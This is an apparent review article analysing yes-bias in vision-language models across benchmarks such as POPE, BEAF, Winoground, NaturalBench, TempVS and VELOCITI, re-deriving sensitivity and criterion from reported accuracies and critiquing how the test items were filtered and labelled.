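Chan and colleagues ran POPE again with LLaVA-1.5 7B. They report accuracy and the True-rate, and because the labels are balanced, these determine the other columns:

| POPE version | Accuracy | True-rate | Positive accuracy | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
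|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4% | 49.7% | 90.1% | 9.3% | 2.61 | +0.02 |
| Popular | 88.0% | 52.1% | 90.1% | 14.1% | 2.36 | −0.11 |
| Adversarial | 82.2% | 57.9% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 1.94 | −0.32 |

On the adversarial items, positive accuracy is 90.1%, which is the overall accuracy of 82.2% plus the 7.9 points by which the True-rate exceeds 50%. The model recognised 1,351 of the 1,500 present objects in both the random and popular versions, and 1,352 in the adversarial version. It wrongly accepted 139 of the 1,500 absent objects in the random version, 212 in the popular version and 385 in the adversarial version.

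So the whole change comes from the negative items. The criterion c becomes more negative, but harder negatives lower c even when the threshold stays the same, and nothing in a question about a chair indicates which version it belongs to.

POPE makes only the questions about absent objects harder. A reverse test could combine questions about present objects that seem out of place, such as a couch on a beach, with questions about randomly chosen absent ones. Accuracy on the present objects would probably drop, and the same model might then appear to lean towards "No".

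Leaving aside errors in POPE's labels, the rerun counts against a general preference for "Yes" in LLaVA-1.5 7B. Such a preference should also appear when the test asks about absent objects that don't fit the scene, such as an airplane in a dining room, but in that version wrong "Yes" and wrong "No" answers are almost equally common. The adversarial version does show that the model can answer "Yes" just because an object would fit the scene.

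### Pairs that differ in one image

Minimal pairs deal with the lopsidedness, because the positive and the negative item share nearly everything. A model that can't tell them apart will usually give both the same answer, and the answer it repeats shows which way it leans. For balanced pairs,

True-rate − 50% = (share of pairs with "Yes" twice − share with "No" twice) / 2

In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) made such pairs by removing objects from the 500 photographs that POPE uses. Software outlined an object and filled the gap with plausible background, then people retouched leftovers such as shadows or a cat's tail, producing 1,727 edited photographs. If the apple is gone, the answer to "Is there an apple in this image?" should change from "Yes" to "No".

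LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Yes" for 93.9% of the objects before their removal and for 61.4% afterwards. The latter figure is more than twice its false-alarm rate on POPE's adversarial items. It answered both questions correctly in 32.6% of pairs and both incorrectly in 0.1%. It answered "Yes" twice in 61.3% of pairs, about ten times as often as it answered "No" twice (6.0%). The edits didn't simply make its answers erratic, since it changed its answer for only 5.6% of the objects that remained in the images.

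The removed objects may have left some traces. Moon and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to compare each object's name with the patch where it had been. The average score fell from 53.7 to 47.9 after the removal. They take this as a sign that the removal worked, but it's hard to say whether the drop is large without the score of an unrelated object for comparison.

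Overall accuracy hides most of the problem because many of BEAF's 26,118 questions concern objects that the editing didn't touch. On the full set, LLaVA-1.5 7B scores 79.7%, with a false-alarm rate of about 25%. Shikra, a model of similar size trained to locate objects, did much better on questions about removed objects. Its "Yes" answers fell from 83.9% to 31.6% when the objects were removed.

HallusionBench applies the same idea to a wider range of pictures. Guan and colleagues collected 165 original images, including optical illusions, charts, maps, posters and short sequences of video frames. They made 181 edited versions by flipping images, reversing the order of frames, or changing text, objects or colours. When they swapped Delaware and Arizona on one map, GPT-4V gave the same answer as it had without any map. The benchmark also asks some questions without an image to test how a model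 answers from prior knowledge.

A wrong "Yes" about an edited map may come from a bias towards "Yes", from poor map reading or from knowledge of the real map, a difficulty that BEAF mostly avoids. The models also weren't all biased in the same direction. InstructBLIP had leaned towards "Yes" on POPE, but here its share of "yes" answers was 13 percentage points below the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes", so a bias measured on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

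### Pairs that differ in one phrase

A false caption can be as close to the truth as an edited photograph. For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had experts put together sets of two images and two captions, with the same words in a different order in each caption. One set has "there is some grass in a mug" and "there is a mug in some grass". As with the two sentences about Fred, spotting the objects isn't enough to tell the captions apart. The benchmark has 400 such sets (*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, 2023).

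In its original form, Winoground can't reveal a yes-bias, because matching captions with images only requires a model to rank one combination above another. Chan and colleagues turned the combinations into separate yes/no questions, which makes the model's threshold for answering yes matter.

Some mistakes on Winoground have causes other than word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) found that many items also require common sense or the ability to spot small, blurred objects in low-resolution images. People also struggle with some items. On a small group tagged "pragmatics", crowdworkers matched all four image-caption combinations correctly in only 41% of sets, compared with 93% for the group tagged "symbolic".

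*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the image and changes the caption. In one item, the true caption is "A nicely decorated living room and dining area", and the false one adds a bookshelf. Earlier tests used fixed templates to produce false captions, many of them so odd that text-only models outscored the best models given the images. To fix this, Hsieh and colleagues had language models write fluent false captions, then filtered the items to reduce the remaining clues.

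Making false captions fluent doesn't remove every clue that they are false. In the bookshelf example, the false caption is also longer, as expected whenever the false version adds something. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, for biases. Such clues would help a model reject false captions, though, so they can't be the reason LLaVA-1.5 accepts so many.

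### Natural items that models failed

*NaturalBench* (2024) combines minimal pairs with a search for model failures. Its designers searched ordinary captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP or BLIP-2 mixed up by matching one photograph with the other's caption. The two photographs usually looked alike and had similar captions. The search found about 2,000 pairs in the Flickr30K collection, and annotators removed about 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs.

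ChatGPT then received the two captions and wrote two questions. The answer to one had to be "Yes" for the first photograph and "No" for the second, and the answer to the other had to be the reverse. Two people checked every combination of photograph and question, and the designers kept a combination only if both agreed on the answer. Including those from a second collection of photographs, there were 5,800 yes/no items and 1,800 multiple-choice items in English.

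Each group of two photographs and two questions has four answers, two of each kind. The labels are therefore balanced for every question and for every photograph. Besides ordinary accuracy, NaturalBench has three stricter scores:

- question accuracy: the model answers a question correctly for both photographs (25% by coin toss)
- image accuracy: the model answers both questions correctly for one photograph (25%)
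- group accuracy: the model gets all four right (6.25%)

A model that always answers "Yes" scores zero on all three. The design also prevents models from guessing the answer from the wording. GPT-3.5, trained on half of the questions and answers without the photographs, did no better than chance on the other half. The same kind of training took it well above chance on several older benchmarks. In MME, for instance, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, even though every image in MME has one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".

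The items were chosen because models failed them, so low scores are to be expected. The designers reply that they didn't target any of the question-answering models they tested. That's only partly convincing, because many of those models use an image encoder from the CLIP family, and BLIP-2 itself is among them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models go wrong on everyday photographs. But the selection can't explain why the errors lean toward "Yes". Every question has one photograph for which "Yes" is right and one for which "No" is right, so a model confused by the pair could just as well answer "No" to both.

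### LLaVA-1.5 on the pairs

It rarely does. The table shows how LLaVA-1.5 7B answered the pairs in four of these tests. The BEAF row covers only the removed objects and comes from Moon and colleagues. The other rows are calculated from the accuracy, paired accuracy and True-rate that Chan and colleagues report.

| Test | Accuracy | True-rate | Both right | "Yes" twice | "No" twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
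| BEAF, removed objects | 66% | 78% | 32.6% | 61.3% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| NaturalBench, yes/no | 60% | 86% | 21.6% | 74.3% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| SugarCrepe | 58% | 92% | 15.2% | 84.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Winoground | 53% | 95% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

On Winoground, the model judged 99% of true captions correctly but only 8% of false ones, which averages to a near-chance accuracy of 53%. Random guessing would get both captions right in 25% of pairs, more than three times the model's rate.

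The last column shows that when LLaVA-1.5 gave different answers to the two captions in a pair, it was nearly always right. On SugarCrepe it got both right in 138 pairs and both wrong in one. A model that couldn't tell the captions apart and occasionally said "No" at random would have been right on about half of those pairs. So LLaVA-1.5 has some information about which caption is true, but its threshold for saying "Yes" is so low that it usually accepts both. Scores on NaturalBench rose steeply when models had to give different answers for the two photographs, which fits this interpretation.

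On HallusionBench, the model answered "Yes" to 89.8% of the 951 questions with an image, but "Yes" was correct for 42.2% of them. This works out to 92% accuracy when the correct answer was "Yes" and 12% when it was "No". Its overall accuracy was 45.6%, lower than the 57.8% it would have scored by answering "No" every time.

The answer words themselves may contribute to the bias. The model's paired accuracy was 39.5% on NaturalBench's multiple-choice items, where the options are A and B, and 21.6% on the yes/no items. This comparison is only suggestive because the questions differ, although the photographs come from the same sources.

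These results establish a yes-bias but don't explain why the model's threshold for "Yes" is low. The model may favour "Yes" when it's unsure. Or it may answer a looser question, roughly whether the text suits the picture, for which "Yes" is often a reasonable answer to both captions. The model shows almost no yes-bias on POPE's random items, which fits the second explanation well. Chan and colleagues combine the two ideas, suggesting that the model relies on a coarse impression of its input and defaults to "Yes" when that isn't enough.

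### Larger and newer models

LLaVA-1.5 7B is an old model, and many of its scores are no longer a good guide to what such systems can do. Chan and colleagues also tested close relatives. On Winoground, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which has better training data and sharper image input, had a True-rate of 91% and a paired accuracy of 12.6%. LLaVA-1.5 13B, which is simply larger, had a True-rate of 74% and a paired accuracy of 24.6%. In this small family, size reduced the bias toward "true" more than better data did.

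Qwen2-VL 7B, from 2024, reached 75% accuracy on Winoground and 77% on SugarCrepe. Chan and colleagues report only accuracy for this model, but that limits how large its bias toward "True" can be. On a balanced test, a model with 75% accuracy can answer "True" on at most 75% of items, the 50% that are true plus the 25% it gets wrong if every error is a false alarm.

A later edition of *NaturalBench* has results up to 2025. The last column is the share of questions for which the model gave the same answer for both photographs, worked out from accuracy and question accuracy:

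| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 12.7% | 59% |

The original claim that the best models trail people by more than 50 points in group accuracy is out of date. The gap is 37 points with o3, and both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro now have successors.

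All but one of the models tested have lower question accuracy than image accuracy, which means they more often repeat an answer when the photograph changes than when the question does. The repeated answer need not be "Yes", because these figures include the multiple-choice items, where the models tended to favour B. The figures also depend on the test procedure. Combining the two accuracies that Chan and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5 7B gives about 62% for the full set, five points below the figure in the table.

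### False statements in several languages

Newer models can still readily accept false statements when the language changes. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (*Once Correct, Still Wrong*, 2026) collected 9,990 photographs from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa and wrote one true statement and two false ones for each. For a picture of a traditional dagger, the true statement is that it is a khanjar, and the false ones are that it is a ceremonial sword and that it is a hunting knife. Every statement is available in English, Modern Standard Arabic, and the Egyptian and Levantine dialects, and the model judges each statement separately.

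GPT-4.1 wrote the material as multiple-choice questions. Mousi and colleagues then dropped the questions that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly from the text alone. This filter removes easily guessed questions but doesn't select for errors by the models under test.

Their main measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate. It is the share of photographs for which a model accepts at least one false statement, counting only photographs whose true statement it also accepts. A model that always answers "True" would score 100%, and one that answers by coin toss would score 75%. The table compares the rate in English with the average for the two dialects when models are given a plain true/false prompt.

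| Model | Positive accuracy, English → dialects | Negative accuracy, English → dialects | Hallucination rate, English → dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% → 88% | 94% → 90% | 10% → 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94% → 93% | 88% → 79% | 19% → 32% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% → 71% | 93% → 92% | 12% → 15% |
| AIN | 93% → 97% | 91% → 38% | 14% → 79% |

In English, all four models are far from the near-constant "Yes" of 2023. In the dialects, Fanar-Oryx leans toward "No" and AIN toward "Yes", although both are Qwen models with further training on Arabic and they judged the same statements about the same photographs. Fanar-Oryx rejected many more true statements than it did in English, and nearly as many false ones. AIN accepted most of the false statements, and more of the true ones than it did in English.

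This is better evidence of a change in bias than POPE provides. AIN's positive accuracy would have stayed the same if the dialects had only made false statements harder to reject, and it would have dropped if they had made everything harder to understand without changing the bias. The result is still less certain because the dialect versions are machine translations, and annotators who checked 15% of the items agreed on whether a statement was correct only about 78% of the time.

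The hallucination rate mostly reflects negative accuracy, with two chances to fail instead of one. If a model's errors on the two false statements were independent of each other and of its answer to the true one, the rate would be 1 minus the square of negative accuracy. That formula gives 86% for AIN in the dialects, against a measured 79%, and 12% for Qwen3-VL-32B in English, against a measured 10%. Mousi and colleagues point out that the rate also makes a model that rejects nearly everything look good, and they recommend reading it together with positive accuracy.

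When models were asked to give a justification after the answer, the hallucination rate fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language variety and stayed the same in the other. The justification came after the answer, so only the request for it could have affected the answer. Positive accuracy also fell in ten of the twelve, so the request seems mainly to have made models less likely to say "True". This helped AIN overall in the dialects, where its negative accuracy rose from 38% to 72% and its positive accuracy fell from 97% to 91%. Fanar-Oryx, which already rejected too many statements, dropped from 71% to 59% in positive accuracy and gained only three points in negative accuracy.

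Asking models for their reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. Mousi and colleagues conclude that it consistently makes models accept more false statements than when they answer first, but Gemma-3-27B accepted fewer in every language variety. Reasoning can also lead models to reject true statements. Qwen3-VL-32B identified the star anise in a picture of chicken biryani but rejected a true statement about it, reasoning that Middle Eastern cooks don't commonly use the spice.

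## What did a test of event order in image sequences find?

False statements in TempVS get only the order of events wrong, whereas those in many of the single-image tests name something that is not in the picture. Song and colleagues tested 38 models on TempVS and concluded that even the strongest lean towards "True". Their data show a lean, but it varies a lot between models and even more with the wording of the statement.

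### From picture stories to statements

Song and colleagues started with about 98,000 image sequences from two cartoon series, a set of film scenes and a collection of personal photo albums from Flickr. They kept 2,085 sequences, most of them five images long, with 9,803 images in total. They dropped sequences whose captions described states, such as owning or loving something, and those with captions or images too alike to tell apart. GPT-4 reduced each remaining caption to a single event, such as "Fred drove in his car". They then required CLIP to match each event in a statement more closely with its own image than with the other event's image.

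A statement combines two or three events from a story. If the images show A before B, the two-event templates are:

| Type | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| before | A before B | B before A |
| after | B after A | A after B |
| then | A. Then, B. | B. Then, A. |
| earlier | B. Earlier, A. | A. Earlier, B. |
| no time word | A. B. | B. A. |

The three-event templates are "A before B, and after that, C", "First, A. Second, B. Third, C.", "A. Later, B. Finally, C." and "A. B. C." Song and colleagues made each false version by picking one of the five other orders at random. They report 7,560 two-event and 2,126 three-event statements. Besides alternating the option letters, they varied the wording of the prompts so that the results would not depend on a single phrasing. The models received each story as one wide picture with numbered images. In a preliminary check, separate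 images gave similar scores.

Each statement comes with a grounding test, in which the model is given one event at a time and has to give the number of the matching image. If it finds the right images but still misjudges the statement, the error probably doesn't come from a failure to recognize the events.

In two other TempVS tasks, a model picks the right order for shuffled sentences or shuffled images from five options instead of answering true or false.

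### Overall scores

Among the models, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, an open model, scored highest on two-event statements (60.3%), and GPT-4o scored highest on three-event statements (64.5%). People scored 82.5% on two-event statements and 81.6% on three-event statements.

Finding the right images helped GPT-4o only a little. It located both events for 60.3% of the two-event statements, and its accuracy on those was 60.1%, against 58.3% overall. Average accuracy across 13 models rose from 54.3% when the events were in neighbouring images to 58.7% when they were four steps apart, perhaps because distant images look less alike.

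Step-by-step reasoning made little difference either. Song and colleagues asked two models to describe each image, explain how the details supported or contradicted the statement, and then answer. On two-event statements, InternVL2.5-78B gained 1.9 points and GPT-4o gained 2.2. On three-event statements, InternVL2.5-78B gained 0.4 points and GPT-4o lost 1.1. The same approach added 14 and 20 points when the task was to put sentences in order. The results are not split by label, so reasoning could have changed how often the models answered "True" without much effect on accuracy.

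The human scores have a margin of error of between 6 and 10 points because they come from 60 stories per task, with three answers for each. People also had clearer instructions than the models. Their questionnaire had instructions to check whether the order in the text matched the order of the images, along with two solved examples. The models were typically asked whether the statement was "completely accurate and consistent" with the images, and told to read from left to right.

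People also tended to get the same statements wrong. If their errors had been independent, an accuracy of 82.5% would give a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.42, but the reported value is 0.73. With three answers per statement and about as many "True" answers as "False" ones, that accuracy and kappa are only possible together if at least two of the three answers contradicted the official one on at least a tenth of the statements. The three-event figures give the same estimate. Some of those statements may be hard, but some of the official answers are probably open to dispute.

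### Positive and negative accuracy

Song and colleagues report accuracy on true and false statements separately for five of the strongest models. Each cell below shows accuracy on true statements first and on false statements second, in per cent. A dagger marks the cells where accuracy on false statements is higher. Both InternVL2.5 models are the MPO versions, which had additional training on preferred and rejected answers.

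| Statement type | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-26B | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | InternVL2.5-78B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two events: after | 56.2 / 60.4 † | 59.9 / 62.9 † | 71.4 / 50.6 | 70.7 / 49.1 | 77.9 / 37.1 |
| before | 53.3 / 73.4 † | 66.4 / 66.7 † | 70.6 / 59.0 | 71.6 / 57.9 | 77.1 / 41.4 |
| earlier | 69.1 / 38.5 | 70.8 / 47.0 | 74.1 / 41.5 | 74.3 / 36.8 | 85.9 / 28.8 |
| then | 61.0 / 63.1 † | 65.5 / 59.3 | 71.3 / 50.0 | 73.3 / 44.8 | 86.4 / 35.2 |
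| no time word | 64.0 / 43.4 | 65.3 / 38.7 | 74.4 / 30.1 | 74.4 / 31.6 | 86.4 / 28.3 |
| Three events: before/after | 55.7 / 78.2 † | 66.7 / 72.3 † | 77.7 / 54.6 | 70.7 / 64.0 | 71.2 / 72.0 † |
| first/second/third | 50.4 / 78.9 † | 55.2 / 70.4 † | 76.5 / 45.9 | 65.4 / 67.5 † | 68.4 / 64.1 |
| later/finally | 69.4 / 68.3 | 75.2 / 56.3 | 77.4 / 52.8 | 87.5 / 32.5 | 100.0 / 0.1 |
| no time word | 70.3 / 43.7 | 73.3 / 27.1 | 78.7 / 28.4 | 82.6 / 20.3 | 100.0 / 0.3 |

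Eleven of the 45 cells in the paper's results contradict its claim that these five models always do better on positive statements. Five of these exceptions are for GPT-4o and four are for InternVL2.5-26B. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.3 points for InternVL2.5-26B on "before", but GPT-4o's gap on "first/second/third" is 28.5 points. Even when the results are averaged over the statement types, GPT-4o does better on false three-event statements (67%) than on true ones (61%).

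The claim that models say "True" too often describes the group better than it describes each model. On two-event statements, the five models average 70.8% accuracy on positives and 47.0% on negatives, so they answer "True" about 62% of the time on average. LLaVA-OneVision-72B leans towards "True" on every statement type, while GPT-4o leans towards "True" on some types and "False" on others.

(The paper's column of five-model averages does not match its rows for three-event statements. For true statements without a time word, for instance, it gives 76.3%, but the five figures average 81.0%. The three-event averages used here come from the individual figures.)

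### One ability, two leans

LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B on "then" and GPT-4o on "before" show how differently two models can spend a similar amount of information. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give:

| | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B, "then" | GPT-4o, "before" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive accuracy | 86.4% | 53.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 64.8% | 26.6% |
| True-rate | 75.6% | 40.0% |
| Accuracy | 60.8% | 63.4% |
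| d′ | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| c | −0.74 | +0.27 |
| Accuracy with a neutral threshold | 64% | 64% |

With about 750 statements of each label per type, the margin of error on each d′ is roughly ±0.15, so the two values are practically equal. The positive accuracies alone would make LLaVA-NeXT-Video look far better at judging order, and the negative ones alone would make it look far worse.

This comparison uses different statements, so it doesn't show that the two models perform equally well. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's d′ is 0.53 on the "before" statements that GPT-4o judged, and GPT-4o's d′ is 0.61 on the "then" statements.

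### A model that accepted nearly everything

LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B accepted every true "later/finally" statement and 99.9% of the false ones. It did almost the same on statements about three events without a time word. Taken alone, these two results would suggest that the model ignores the images and always answers "True".

Yet on three-event "before/after" statements, the same model got 71.2% of the true ones and 72.0% of the false ones right, which shows no lean toward "True" and a respectable d′ of about 1.14. The stories come from the same collections and the option letters alternate in the same way. A general preference for the word "True" can't explain both results by itself, because it would affect both kinds of statement. Something about the form of the statement must trigger the lean. Dividing the statement into several sentences alone doesn't explain it, since "First, A. Second,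 B. Third, C." also has three sentences and shows only a slight lean (68.4% and 64.1%).

It is also unclear how the model reached its correct answers. It located both events for 6.5% of the two-event statements, close to the 4% expected from guessing. InternVL2.5-78B-MPO located both for 58.8%, yet the two models have the same overall accuracy on those statements, 58.5%. Song and colleagues suggest that success without grounding may come from patterns a model learned in training. That could be the case here, but the grounding test requires an image number, and a video model might follow a story well enough without being able to number its images.

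### Events told in the order shown

Song and colleagues found that statements are easier when the text mentions the events in the order of the images. They call this an iconicity effect, after similar findings about how people understand stories. The comparison is between "before" and "after", and between "then" and "earlier". These are the averages for the five models, with True-rate and d′ worked out from them:

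| Two-event type | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | True-rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 67.8% | 59.7% | 54.1% | 0.71 |
| after | 67.2% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| then | 71.5% | 50.5% | 60.5% | 0.58 |
| earlier | 74.8% | 38.5% | 68.2% | 0.38 |
| no time word | 72.9% | 34.4% | 69.3% | 0.21 |

The effect comes entirely from the false statements. "Fred carried the groceries after he drove his car" is true, but it mentions the events in reverse order. The false version, "Fred drove his car after he carried the groceries", mentions them in the order of the images. A model that ignores the time word and only checks whether the text follows the order of the images will accept the false sentence and reject the true one. With "before" and "then", this shortcut always gives the right answer.

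If models often used the shortcut, their accuracy on true statements should drop too. But that accuracy is practically the same for "before" and "after", and slightly higher for "earlier" than for "then", so the shortcut alone doesn't explain the results. Models might also be more likely to answer "True" to statements with "after" and "earlier", or false statements of this kind may be harder to reject for some other reason. Scores for each true statement paired with its false counterpart would help distinguish these explanations, but Song and colleagues don't report them.

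Another possibility is that the models favour certain words. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with TempVS, compared the probabilities that models gave to right and wrong Italian descriptions of videos, scored as full sentences. Without the video, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the right description a higher probability in 82% of the pairs where it contained "before", and in 42% of those where it contained "after". For LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the figures were 75% and 36%. Both models therefore seem to favour "before" whatever the video shows.

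On TempVS, models accept "before" statements least often, 54.1% of the time, although that preference would lead us to expect the opposite. The method probably accounts for much of the difference. When Testa and colleagues had the models choose between A and B, instead of comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, accuracy on the time-related pairs rose from 43% to 77% for Qwen and from 44% to 73% for LLaVA. A sentence's probability depends heavily on how common its wording is, and a judgement about its truth may depend on that much less.

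### Statements that are arguably true

One of the false statements without a time word is "Crong received a ball from Pororo. Pororo kicked the ball high." Both events happened. Readers usually assume that a story's sentences follow the order of events, but these two don't specify an order. A model asked whether the statement is accurate and consistent with the images could reasonably answer "True".

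Such statements make up about a tenth of the two-event set and an eighth of the three-event set, so it matters whether they account for the lean. The table shows the True-rate with and without time words, on the assumption that half the statements of each type are true:

| Model | Two events, time word | Two events, none | Three events, time word | Three events, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 60% | 42% | 63% |
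| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 53% | 63% | 50% | 73% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 61% | 72% | 63% | 75% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 63% | 71% | 60% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | 73% | 79% | 67% | 100% |

Three of the five models still lean towards "True" when the doubtful statements are excluded. InternVL2.5-26B's lean almost disappears, and GPT-4o leans towards "False" on three events. On two events, GPT-4o's overall True-rate is close to neutral at 51%, but it is 40% on "before" and 65% on "earlier".

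Human judgments might have helped to settle whether "True" is a fair answer to the reversed sentences, but Song and colleagues publish only the participants' overall accuracy across all types of statement. The participants were also told to compare the two orders, which would have steered them towards "False".

Other labels depend on a convention. One photo album from a fair has the events "We took the black roller coaster", "The lights lit up the night" and "Mom favored the dragon coaster". The templates make the statement "Mom favored the dragon coaster before the lights lit up the night" false. But the photographs don't show when she came to like the coaster, and favoring a coaster isn't really an event. The filter for captions about states missed this one because the original caption called the coaster her "favorite", which isn't a verb.

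Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvOrderBench* that tests that force a choice between orders assume that the frames determine the order. TempVS largely ensures this by telling models to read the images from left to right, which works better for a cartoon plot than for a set of snapshots. TempVS does not offer "can't tell" as an answer.

### What the text-only filter selected

To remove items that a model could answer without the images, Song and colleagues gave the statements to three text-only models (Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B) and discarded every statement that at least two of them got right. They also checked items by hand for ambiguous images and implausible sentences.

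Before filtering, the three models scored 50%, 50% and 54% on two-event statements. After filtering, they scored 18%, 28% and 30%. The drop follows from the filter's rule, which kept only statements that at most one of the three models had answered correctly. Based on these six scores, the filter removed between 39% and 63% of the statements.

Could the filter have produced the lean? If the text models had answered "True" to everything, they would have been right about every true statement, and the filter would have kept only false ones. A vision-language model with the same habit would have scored close to zero. But about half of the remaining statements are true, so either the majority of the three text models had no strong lean, or Song and colleagues restored the balance later.

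The filter did make the test more misleading. A true statement remains if at least two text models called it false, and a false one if at least two called it true. A vision-language model that shares their sense of which statements sound right will lose points on both kinds. All five vision-language models that Song and colleagues tested before and after the filter lost between 6 and 13 points on two-event statements:

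| Model | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | 71.6% | 58.5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 67.6% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 67.1% | 59.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.1% | 54.0% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the model with the strongest lean toward answering "true", lost the most accuracy after the filter. If half the statements were also true before the filter, its accuracy on false statements must have been at least 49% on the full set, compared with 34% on the filtered set. The 34% is therefore a poor estimate of how it handles false statements about order in general. Its accuracy on true statements may also have fallen, so the drop doesn't show that the filter strengthened its lean.

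The filter also moved InternVL2.5-78B from ahead of the 26B version to behind it, and the same happened on three-event statements. The larger model is built on Qwen2.5 72B, one of the three text models used for filtering, so the filter selected statements that the larger model's language component tends to get wrong, while the 26B version uses a different language model. Song and colleagues observe that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on these statements, and at least in this case the selection may be the reason.

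### Scores below 50%

On two-event statements, 13 of the 38 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Janus-Pro-7B scored 35.1% on these and 32.9% on three-event statements. With thousands of items, those scores are much too low to be due to chance.

One possible explanation is the filter, since a model that judges mostly by the text can easily fall below 50% on statements that misled other models in the same way. Another is invalid answers. Song and colleagues list failure to follow the answer format among the causes of poor results, but they don't report how many replies failed this way. A model that gave invalid replies to 30% of the statements and guessed on the rest would score about 35%. A count of invalid answers would make the two explanations easy to separate.

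For the same reason, the gap between 50% and a model's score is not a good measure of how much the images improve its answers. Qwen2.5 72B scored 29.5% on the remaining two-event statements without the images. InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, which uses the same language model with further training, scored 58.5% with the images.

### The split of labels

Song and colleagues describe the answers as evenly distributed over the option letters, and their table of sizes gives only the total number of statements. The scores reveal how many are true. Averaged over the five two-event types, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B got 82.7% of the true statements and 34.2% of the false ones right. Its overall accuracy was 58.5%. With p for the share of true statements,

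82.7p + 34.2(1 − p) = 58.5

which makes p almost exactly 50%. The other four models give 50% or 51%. The calculation assumes that the types are equally common, as the paper says. Label balance therefore seems to have survived the filtering, and an excess of "True" answers really is an excess.

The number of statements is less certain. If 2,126 three-event statements are spread evenly over four types and two labels, about 266 are false "later/finally" statements. A single correct answer would then score 0.4%, so LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 0.1% would be impossible. The model's overall score fits a value near zero, so the 0.1% isn't a misprint for a larger number. An appendix, however, gives 2,126 as the number of event groups. If each group supplied a true and a false statement of every type, 0.1% would mean two or three correct answers out of 2,126. The test would then be several times larger than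 stated, with many more statements about the same few events.

### Later use of TempVS

The published scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two papers from 2026 cite TempVS but don't run it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TPRU*, trained small models to put images in order. They describe TempVS as a test that resists shortcuts through text or images alone, but they measured their models' progress on other benchmarks. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, cite the gap between people and models on TempVS, and found that newer open models were mostly near chance at noticing when two neighbouring frames had been swapped. These sources therefore don't show whether current models still accept the false statements in TempVS.

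## Does the same lean appear in video and in newer tests of event order?

Many video models answer "Yes" too often, but some answer "No" too often, and several recent tests of event order can't detect a lean either way. Because a video shows several people and events in turn, a false statement can mention only things that appear on screen and still give the wrong order or person, as with the two sentences about Fred.

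### The wrong person or the wrong order

In *VELOCITI*, Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues test this with 864 ten-second film clips. They used a language model to turn existing annotations of who does what into 3,101 true captions. From these they built seven tests that pair a true caption with a false one, and people checked every item.

In one clip, a man in grey trousers spins on one leg. One test's false caption attributes the spin to a warrior in brown, who isn't in the clip, and another's attributes it to a man in a black hat, who is. The second kind of false caption was harder for models. LLaVA-OneVision-72B got both the true and the false caption right in 63.7% of pairs when the wrong person was absent from the clip and in 45.4% when he was present. Qwen2-VL 7B fell from 39.1% to 13.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 60.1% to 49.7%. With false actions, the pattern reversed for LLaVA-OneVision-72B,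 which scored 45.1% when the action came from elsewhere in the clip and 33.1% when a language model had invented a plausible one.

These scores are paired accuracy, so random guessing would score 25%. People averaged 93.0% over the seven tests. Saravanan and colleagues compare this strict scoring with an older rule, which only requires a model to give "Yes" a higher probability for the true caption than for the false one. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 83.6% under the older rule and 43.1% under the strict one. In the roughly 40% of pairs that account for the difference, it ranked the captions correctly but gave both the same answer.

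To find out which answer, we need the two accuracies separately. Saravanan and colleagues report how often each model accepted the true caption, and how often it rejected the false one in the pairs where it had accepted the true one. The false captions in the other pairs could all be right or all be wrong, which confines the True-rate to a range:

| Model on VELOCITI | True captions accepted | False caption rejected, if the true one was accepted | True-rate |
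|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 93.9% | 17.1% | 86–89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.8% | 25.4% | 84–86% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 85.9% | 38.1% | 70–77% |
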